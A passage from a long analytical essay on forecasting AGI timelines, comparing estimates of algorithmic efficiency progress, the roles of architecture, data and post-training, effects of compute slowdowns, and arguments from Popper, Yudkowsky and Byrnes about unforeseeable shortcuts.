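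The *Rosetta Stone* paper, which Ho also led, replaces loss with a capability score. It combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Capability then depends on training compute F:

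C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the efficiency gain for that year is e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the paper compares models of different sizes within the same family, since these share algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models give an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. Better algorithms alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total improvement.

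The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Estimating k from the LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the confidence intervals for the three families together span 1x to 50x. Estimating k from all models instead of within families lowers the result to 2.7x. A simple regression of capability on compute and date gives 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x, but compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate this way. These estimates all use the same collection of benchmark scores, and the highest is more than seven times the lowest.

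In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measure progress by time horizon. In two families of models with fixed algorithms, the time horizon was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by 37%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon grew about 3.3x a year. With fixed algorithms, that growth would have required about 14x more compute each year (3.3^(1/0.454)). Compute grew only about 4x a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5x a year from better algorithms. The paper also estimates 3.5x, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

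That estimate reflects the older, slower trend. With the faster doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives more than 20x a year. Some of the increase may not come from better algorithms, because companies were also using far more compute for reinforcement learning, and the calculation attributes to algorithms any gains that the training-compute figures don't account for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists infer technological progress from growth that labor and capital don't explain.

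| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | none given |
| Gundlach | Speedrun to a fixed loss | 1.6x, or 2.2x with better data | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of loss | 2.7x | 1.5x to 64x with updated data |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical model of time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
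| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, k from model families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Cheapest model at each level | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across levels |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Simple regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level | 16x (median) | 2x to 30,000x across levels |

### Catching up and pushing the frontier

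Scher distinguishes two rates that people often call by the same name. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the best models, for a given growth in compute. A regulator who limits the size of training runs needs the catch-up rate, because it determines when a dangerous model will fit under the limit. Forecasting AGI requires the frontier rate, because nobody has built AGI yet.

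Catching up is probably easier than being first to reach a new capability level, because developers can distil a better model and know in advance that the goal is possible, and sometimes how a competitor reached it. Retraining to a fixed score and finding the model that took the least compute at each level both measure catch-up, so Scher's 16x and 60x are poor inputs for an AGI forecast, as Scher partly acknowledges in the title.

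The frontier rate is harder to measure. To know how much of the progress since GPT-4 came from algorithms, someone would have to train GPT-4 again with the methods of 2023 and, say, a hundred times the compute, which no one has done. Researchers instead use statistical models to infer the result from smaller models. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of 6x is the best attempt so far to measure the frontier directly, because it follows the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. Including the distilled models only lowers the estimate to 5x, which suggests that distillation isn't the main reason the estimate is high. But even the data that excludes them may contain models whose distillation wasn't disclosed.

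Frontier progress could also be faster than catch-up when both are expressed as savings in compute. If extra compute adds less and less capability at the frontier, matching any improvement in algorithms takes more compute there. In the *Rosetta Stone* equation, halving k while b keeps rising at the same pace turns a gain of 6x a year into one of about 34x, even though capability improves no faster.

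### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well but used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute requirement fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this pair to show how its direct method can go wrong. OpenAI was probably already more efficient than xAI when Grok 4 came out, a month before GPT-5, so the calculation treats a difference between two companies as a change over time. If GPT-5 had come out a year after Grok 4, the same difference would have implied a believable 5x a year. The method can therefore give almost any rate for two models released close together.

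Fitting a line through more models reduces this problem but does not remove it. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the starting point for the four highest levels on the index. The resulting rates were all above 100,000,000x a year, and one was about 10^16x. Scher gave those levels no weight in the average. In Scher's main analysis, the line that falls 30,000x a year starts with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute.

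A commenter on Scher's post argued that such models account for the whole result, because xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from about 60x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter accepted that this refuted the objection but still thought the method unreliable, since its results vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter. Even so, the two made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model, would fall in a year. The commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold, and Scher expected 20-fold.

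### Other sources of error

Differences between developers also distort statistical models. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any date. Whitfill points out that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If those with worse algorithms use more data to compensate, data will look less useful than it is, and the model will attribute too much of the improvement to time. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, both errors are reversed.

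Some evidence suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent for how much data helps is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the study overstated progress in the use of data by a factor of nine. If the overall rate were too high by the same factor on a logarithmic scale, 2.7x a year would shrink to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The *Rosetta Stone* paper largely avoids the problem by estimating k within families, but this leaves very few models to work with.

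Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute because leading companies seldom publish it. Random errors in these estimates don't cancel out when a method looks for the model with the least compute at each level, because it tends to pick models whose compute has been greatly underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because of a few wrong database entries. Limiting the analysis to the most reliable compute figures still gives a median of 13x, so such errors probably don't explain the whole result. Missing models can also distort it. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out for lack of a good compute estimate.

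Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make newer models look more efficient than they are. To check for this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with benchmarks on which they had not. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference that equals two to three months' progress and was not statistically significant. The test can't detect tuning that raises scores on both groups without making models more useful. An index of recent benchmarks also favors recent models. For example, the Artificial Analysis index now tests whether models can use software tools on their own, which few developers were training them to do in 2023.

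Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. The 2024 study measured only pre-training, so it missed the gains from reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. Later studies include some of these gains in their capability scores, but mostly leave the compute that produced them out of their compute figures, which makes algorithms look more efficient than they are. Scher thinks this compute was under 10% of the pre-training total for most of the models in question, though not for Grok 4.

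According to estimates listed by Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques usually gave gains equivalent to 5x to 30x more training compute, and early reasoning models gave about 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. These are one-time gains, so calculating a yearly rate would also require knowing how often new ones arrive. Anthropic has published a yearly figure of 3x but described it as informal and gave no reasoning for it.

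### Which rate should a forecast use?

In February 2026 Ho reviewed this evidence in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess was that better algorithms, including post-training, cut the compute requirement about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. His own 2024 study had put the rate much lower, at 3x. Ho said that the evidence was weak and that his estimate could easily change. He believed in fast progress mainly because the results of quite different methods are all consistent with it. He also cited gpt-oss-20b, whose improvement over GPT-3 at the same training compute works out to 2x to 5x a year.

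Other recent figures are lower. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei had access to data that outsiders don't, but did not publish the basis for the guess. Genewein and colleagues cite the 6x estimate but use 3x in their own forecast to be conservative.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen 5x to 10x a year. It attributes about 3x a year to better algorithms, after limiting the data to open models to reduce the effect of competition on prices and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is only weak evidence against the very highest rates of algorithmic progress, because a method can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, or the reverse.

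The newest estimate, from Tadepalli in October 2026, is about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. It is an average of four older measurements, with half the weight on the price data. The other three are the 2024 language-model study, the work on image recognition, and a measurement of about 1.1x a year that counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Tadepalli was right to emphasize running costs, because the question was how fast a fixed stock of chips could support more AI researchers. Running costs are less relevant to the compute needed to train AGI, so the new average is not a strong reason to abandon Ho's higher figure. Epoch AI's list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no estimate of the rate later than Ho's.

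For a forecast of AGI, 3x a year is probably too low, since it comes mainly from a study that left out post-training. Rates of 16x or more are probably too high, because they measure how fast developers catch up. A rate between 3x and 10x is easiest to defend, but the evidence doesn't clearly favor either end. In the forecasting formula, these rates add about 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude a year. Ho's 80% range is wider, from 0.3 to 1.7.

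Better data could narrow this uncertainty considerably. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms to training runs, which would remove the bias from developers' own choices. The leading AI companies are best placed to run these experiments because they know how much compute they used at each stage of training and could retrain their old designs at larger sizes. However, a test near the frontier would take up chips they could otherwise use for a new model.

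## Where do efficiency gains come from, and how long can they continue?

Forecasting gains of 3x or 10x a year means assuming that whatever caused the past gains will continue. Researchers may keep having new ideas for decades, but if most of the gains came from training larger models, or from choosing better text out of a limited supply, they will slow when companies run short of chips or text.

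### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000x efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies for language models between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations. In each one, they replaced one part of a modern model with its older counterpart and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They used a transformer with 3.6 million weights, about 1/50,000 the size of GPT-3.

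Most of the improvements had small effects. The two largest gains were 1.87x each. One came from AdamW, a newer method of adjusting the weights, and the other from a better way of keeping signals at a similar size as they pass through the network. A newer encoding of word positions gave 1.44x, and newer schedules for the learning rate gave less than 1.05x. The papers that first proposed such improvements generally reported larger gains.

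The gains also didn't multiply. The separate results for four of the improvements multiply to 3.43x, but reverting all four at once made a difference of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part of a modern model with its older version can likewise make that part look more valuable than it was. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100x, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

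### How one invention can look like steady progress

Much of the missing factor came from the transformer. Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and compared their losses. According to Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that it is greater in larger training runs.

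Those two measurements show how a single invention can look like yearly progress. Training compute has grown about 4.2x a year, and at that rate a 30-fold increase takes 2.4 years. If a developer switched from LSTMs to transformers at 10^15 FLOP and then only increased compute at that rate, its advantage over LSTMs would rise from 6.3x to 26x in that time. Anyone measuring against LSTMs would record algorithmic progress of 1.8x a year, even though nobody had improved the algorithm since the switch.

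The measured rate of efficiency progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

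The other large scale-dependent improvement came from correcting how developers split extra compute between network size and data. Until 2022, they followed a rule that put most of it into larger networks. DeepMind's scaling law, which the Direct Approach uses, implies that network size and data should grow about equally. Switching to the new rule makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed nearly 10x at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

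Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the 2025 value of a trend line through notable models, though the largest runs were far bigger. The total gain over LSTMs at that scale is 21,400x. The transformer accounts for 846x, the corrected balance of network and data for nearly 10x, and everything else for about 2.5x. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. For 2023 the total is 6,930x, or 2.2x a year, about a third of the 22,000x they set out to explain. A later revision lowers the 2023 total to 3,360x and attributes 72% of it, again on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers.

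Forethought calculates how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had not grown. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 155x instead of 21,400x, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155x gain comes from the transformer.

### How far can those curves be trusted?

The largest experiment used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs all stayed under 10^17, so the result for 10^23 extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM with nearly that much compute, and a small error in the slope would produce a very large error at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. If the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP are right, the 2023 total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. Without that assumption, it ranges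 from 17x to 2.16 million x.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. However, the 2x for mixture of experts may be too low at large scale. Forethought cites one study that estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

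The total is therefore very uncertain, but the direction is much better supported, because the transformer's advantage quadrupled within the range the experiments covered.

An earlier study from the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help only with a lot of compute. The team tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three compute-independent improvements together gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones either had no effect or slightly hurt the model, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind the essay. One of them, multi-query attention, saves memory, which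 matters little until a model is large.

Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements produced perhaps 99% of all past gains. That figure comes mainly from the literature and depends on classifying the transformer as compute-dependent. This is doubtful, because in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues even an old-style transformer was 4.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at the smallest scale. The transformer therefore meets Josephson's definition of compute-independent.

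The distinction matters for forecasting because researchers can discover an improvement with little compute if it already works in small models, even if most of its value appears only in larger ones. Davidson has similarly argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders can afford. Both could be right, because finding an advance as important as the transformer might take less compute than a frontier training run but still much more than finding the transformer did.

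### Better data

A rival explanation, which Beren Millidge defends in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data was larger and included vast amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that other models had generated. Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data. Each took in around $1 billion a year, apparently mostly from AI developers. Some of that money pays doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and explain their reasoning.

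Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small version of this experiment. It takes one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trains combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable between collections of text, it scores the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

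| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Efficiency gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model design and training method | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

Multiplying the separate gains gives 44x, which is more than the actual combined gain, so the benefits of better data and better models partly overlap.

This result doesn't contradict the one from Gundlach and colleagues, who kept the data fixed. The data experiment tested only transformers, so it excludes the largest architectural change, which happened before the first year it covers. It also measures only savings in compute, but many changes to model design since 2019 were valuable because they stopped very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

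It is unclear whether a gain of 12x would hold at the frontier, since the largest training runs of 2026 use about a hundred million times as much compute. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a lot, but a large one can train on mediocre text and still learn the useful parts. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering the data hurts performance once there is enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at an intermediate scale, between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, in which the best dataset had a claimed gain of 10x, although most common web datasets were within 3x of one another.

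OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. A model called nanochat, which cost $73 to train, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that better data contributed the most to this 600-fold saving, at 8x, followed by cheaper hardware at 6x, better learning algorithms at 5x and fitting the software more closely to the chips at 2.5x. Gains from fitting software to chips have a firm limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

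Progress from better data may also be narrower than it looks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 could probably recall more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers those. Millidge came to expect AGI somewhat later because this progress needs so much expert-made material, and covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

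### What neither explanation accounts for

If the scale-dependent gains and the data gains were independent, their yearly rates of 2.2x and 1.5x would multiply to about 3.4x. That is close to the older estimates for pre-training but well short of Ho's best guess of 10x a year overall. To reach 10x, post-training would have to supply the remaining 3x, which neither set of experiments measured. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is scale-dependent too, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward it. However, no one has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for LSTMs and transformers.

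Epoch AI has pointed out other observations that are hard to explain. In the year before its February 2026 essay, AI became more capable without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does. But some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, which is hard to explain by better data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had grown 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough for that. Better data and larger scale probably both contribute, but nobody has found a combination of the two that fits all the numbers.

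### If compute slows, do algorithms slow too?

Slower growth in compute would hold back algorithmic progress in two ways. Scale-dependent improvements would stop gaining value as quickly, and researchers would have less compute for testing new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the need for experiments with an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

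A is the accumulated efficiency gain and E is the compute spent on experiments. β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, A soon settles into constant growth as well:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so efficiency would grow almost as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. The paper assumes that training compute and experimental compute rise together and that the time horizon is a power of effective compute. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

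This means that a slowdown in compute growth lengthens the forecast wait much more. In the worked example near the start, closing a million-fold gap took 5.8 years. Suppose compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3.6x to 1.9x a year. If algorithms still improve 3x a year, the wait rises to 7.9 years. If they slow in proportion, to 1.7x a year, it rises to 11.6 years.

The paper bases its forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply growth at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth after that. Under these projections, a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress falls in the period of slower growth. The delays could be longer still if extra compute adds less and less to the time horizon. The Llama and Qwen model families provide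 weak evidence of this effect, and including it delays even a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

The model leaves out researchers' labour on the assumption that compute is the real constraint. Including labour changes little as long as the researchers are human. With staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

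These dates already look too late. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of one working week in September 2026. A working month is only two doublings away, and METR's latest trend reaches it in spring 2027. The time horizon also now grows nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as it used to, which is a problem for the theory. If its growth were strictly proportional to growth in research compute, the latter would have had to speed up just as much. The rapid increase in reinforcement learning may account for some of the speed-up. Better data or help from AI, which the model leaves out, could account for the rest. A compute slowdown would probably still slow algorithmic progress, but by less than the model implies.

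Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projected that growth in compute would slow by around 2029, as companies ran into limits on investment or chip production, and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later. The slowdown hardly matters to a forecast that puts AGI before 2029, but it matters a great deal to one that puts it in the late 2030s.

Gains from data also have a limit. Most of the text collections in the September 2026 experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully can only help so much. Synthetic data might get around this limit, but the experiment didn't test it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

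### How much improvement is left?

Forethought has also estimated how far software could improve before reaching its limits. It starts from a future AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, and assumes that training this AI takes 10^28 FLOP. Human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, as in Cotra's lifetime anchor, so the AI's training would be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, or two to six with uncertainty included.

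Algorithms could also become more efficient than human learning, because a childhood is not ideal training data and the brain has to grow, stay alive and fit inside a skull. Forethought asked various people how much could be gained by removing such constraints. Their guesses added up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, but Forethought lowered the top of that range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. This brings the estimated total room for improvement to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

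Cotra capped gains from 2020 to the end of the century at between 100x and 100,000x, depending on the anchor. Progress of 3x a year since 2020 comes to about 700x, already above her 100x cap for two of the anchors. Her caps were probably too low, but that doesn't make Forethought's range reliable. The part of that range beyond the brain is a collection of opinions, and one of the people behind the estimate has agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider. The estimate also can't show whether software will hit a limit before AGI, because it starts from an AI that has already automated AI research. The comparison with the brain is the more useful part for forecasting AGI.

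### How little does a person need to learn?

People learn from far less data than leading AI models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from Patel's website, assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times the person's total.

One common reply is that larger models need less data, and the brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, is larger than any current model. DeepMind's scaling law shows how far this can go. When a developer divides compute optimally between network and data, the two reducible parts of the loss have a fixed ratio:

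A / N^0.34 = (0.28 / 0.34) × B / D^0.28 ≈ 0.82 × B / D^0.28

An infinitely large network would make the left-hand side zero. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. This is far below 500,000, so a larger model of the same kind can't close the gap.

Another reply is that humans got most of their training from evolution. The essay's objection is that the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning algorithm and some useful assumptions about the world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that these assumptions, together with years of earlier experience, explain most of the human advantage. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent well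 over a decade learning how objects and people move, while many of the AI systems in such comparisons start with no earlier experience.

In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that this makes the driving comparison unfair but thinks a real gap remains. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could train on 18 years' worth of virtual worlds, videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also doubts that rich sensory experience explains the difference, since people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. The essay's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but expects learning like a person to take more compute.

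The brain also does far more computation per word than a language model does. Dividing 10^24 FLOP by 200 million words gives about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word. A training run of 10^27 FLOP on 100 trillion tokens uses 10^13 FLOP per token, or 500 times less. The human advantage of 500,000x in data therefore shrinks to about 1,000x in compute. An algorithm that learned from as few words as a child does, but did as much computation on each word as a brain, would reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000.

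The energy comparison has a similar limitation, because part of the brain's advantage comes from better hardware, which no new algorithm would supply. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 18 years of learning takes roughly 3 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data centre uses in 11 seconds. But at 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs about 50 trillion operations per joule, more than AI chips achieve in training.

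## Can a shortcut to AGI be foreseen?

A shortcut is a method that reaches AGI with far less compute or research than extrapolation of current methods implies. An algorithm that learns from as few words as a child does would be one, but nobody knows how to write it. Forecasters could try to identify the next shortcut before it arrives or, more modestly, estimate how often shortcuts arrive.

### Popper's argument

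The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." To predict a discovery in full, one has to state it, and anyone who can state it has already made it. For example, if a researcher in 2016 had been able to describe the transformer well enough to work out what it would do, they would have invented it a year before it was published.

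This rules out naming a shortcut in any useful detail, but not estimating a rate. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Forecasters who assume that algorithms improve 3x a year likewise don't know which ideas will produce the gain. But the rate of large shortcuts is harder to estimate because they are rare, while insurers have millions of cases. Scott Alexander, for example, bases his estimate of a 25% chance of another transformer-sized discovery within three years on the date of a single event.

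Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the kind of prediction that Popper's argument allows. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes him betting that someone will find a new architecture as big an improvement on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM. Altman predicted the size of the discovery but didn't claim to have found it. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, takes the bet as an admission that scaling alone won't produce AGI. That doesn't follow, because a better architecture could make AGI cheaper to build without being necessary for it.

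### Yudkowsky's case against compute anchors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that forecasts like Cotra's calculate the computing power needed to build AGI by a method that its builders will not use. He writes that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power can be usefully graphed.

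Yudkowsky thinks the brain's FLOP figure is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than its power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently.

His historical evidence is that forecasters have repeatedly failed to foresee how AI would use its computing power. When Moravec made his forecast in 1988, chess programs worked by searching through moves, and hardly anyone imagined spending millions of times more computation on training a program than on running it. In 2007, the leading entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings still averaged the output of 107 separate models. Larger networks hardly worked better at that time, so its designers didn't train one enormous network instead.

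Yudkowsky predicts that researchers will find ways to reach AGI with less computation, but he doesn't claim to know the next method. He suggests that in 1960, researchers with unlimited computing power might have had no quicker way to AGI than rerunning evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. By 2021 they had gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, and the computation required had fallen by roughly ten orders of magnitude. Nobody in 1960 could have named gradient descent as the replacement, but researchers could have expected to find something that needed less computation than evolution, because they look for such methods and seldom forget the ones they find.

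Cotra's model already accounted for better algorithms by including a halving time for the compute required. Yudkowsky replies that this describes people doing the same thing more efficiently, whereas he expects them to do something else.

His one example of what a shift might look like was mixture of experts, though he added that he didn't particularly expect it to succeed. Many leading models now use it, including DeepSeek-V3, and it has become part of the ordinary trend. The example shows how hard it is to name a shortcut in advance, even for an attentive critic.

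Yudkowsky also raises a weak point in his own argument. If Cotra's estimate is almost uninformative about the date of AGI, it is hard to see how he can know that the estimate is too late. He concedes this and separates the two claims. He thinks biological estimates are uninformative and expects AGI sooner for other reasons, so his argument against the anchors doesn't itself give a date for AGI.

### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

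Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a more specific shortcut. He thinks language models will never be able to do certain things, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm that resembles the brain's.

His main evidence is that the brain exists. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm built from about 100 million similar units, with a design simple enough to fit in the genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Neuroscientists don't know how it works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Byrnes can't describe the shortcut, but he can point to the brain as the place to look for it.

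He guesses that this algorithm could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Spread over the 10^9 seconds of Cotra's lifetime anchor, this is 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which is a fiftieth of her figure for the brain and close to Moravec's from 1988. The guess therefore holds only if the brain's computation is near the low end of estimates and the algorithm learns about as efficiently as a person does.

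Byrnes also expects that once the method produces its first impressive results, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, compared with the millions in AI 2027. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better and faster than people at essentially everything. His estimate leaves out the work needed to get those first results, which he thinks is most of the total.

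Byrnes bases this on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that by the time it could do impressive intellectual work, its designers would have solved nearly every problem between it and superintelligence. He expects the whole transition to take two years at most.

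A commenter on the essay objects that a weaker version of the algorithm would come first. Language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to get this good. Developers would probably combine an early brain-like algorithm with language models, and run it on a huge cluster long before anyone could run it on a gaming chip. The commenter also estimates that a Go program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players. This is a good objection to the suddenness of Byrnes's scenario, though it doesn't settle whether the algorithm exists. If the commenter is right, forecasters would see the shortcut in capability trends before it produced AGI.

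Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare. But he argues that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, citing wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The proof supports his point that a solution can exist for generations before anyone finds it, but it fits less well with his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and would not find the new method themselves.

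He puts the date at "probably 5–25 years" from 2025 and says that nobody really knows. Evidence against his view is hard to find because he expects the winning approach to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds. His claim about language models is easier to test. They have improved a great deal since he wrote, but the AI that managed a shop lost $62,000 and was still far from being able to found a billion-dollar company.

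### Does an upper bound still help?

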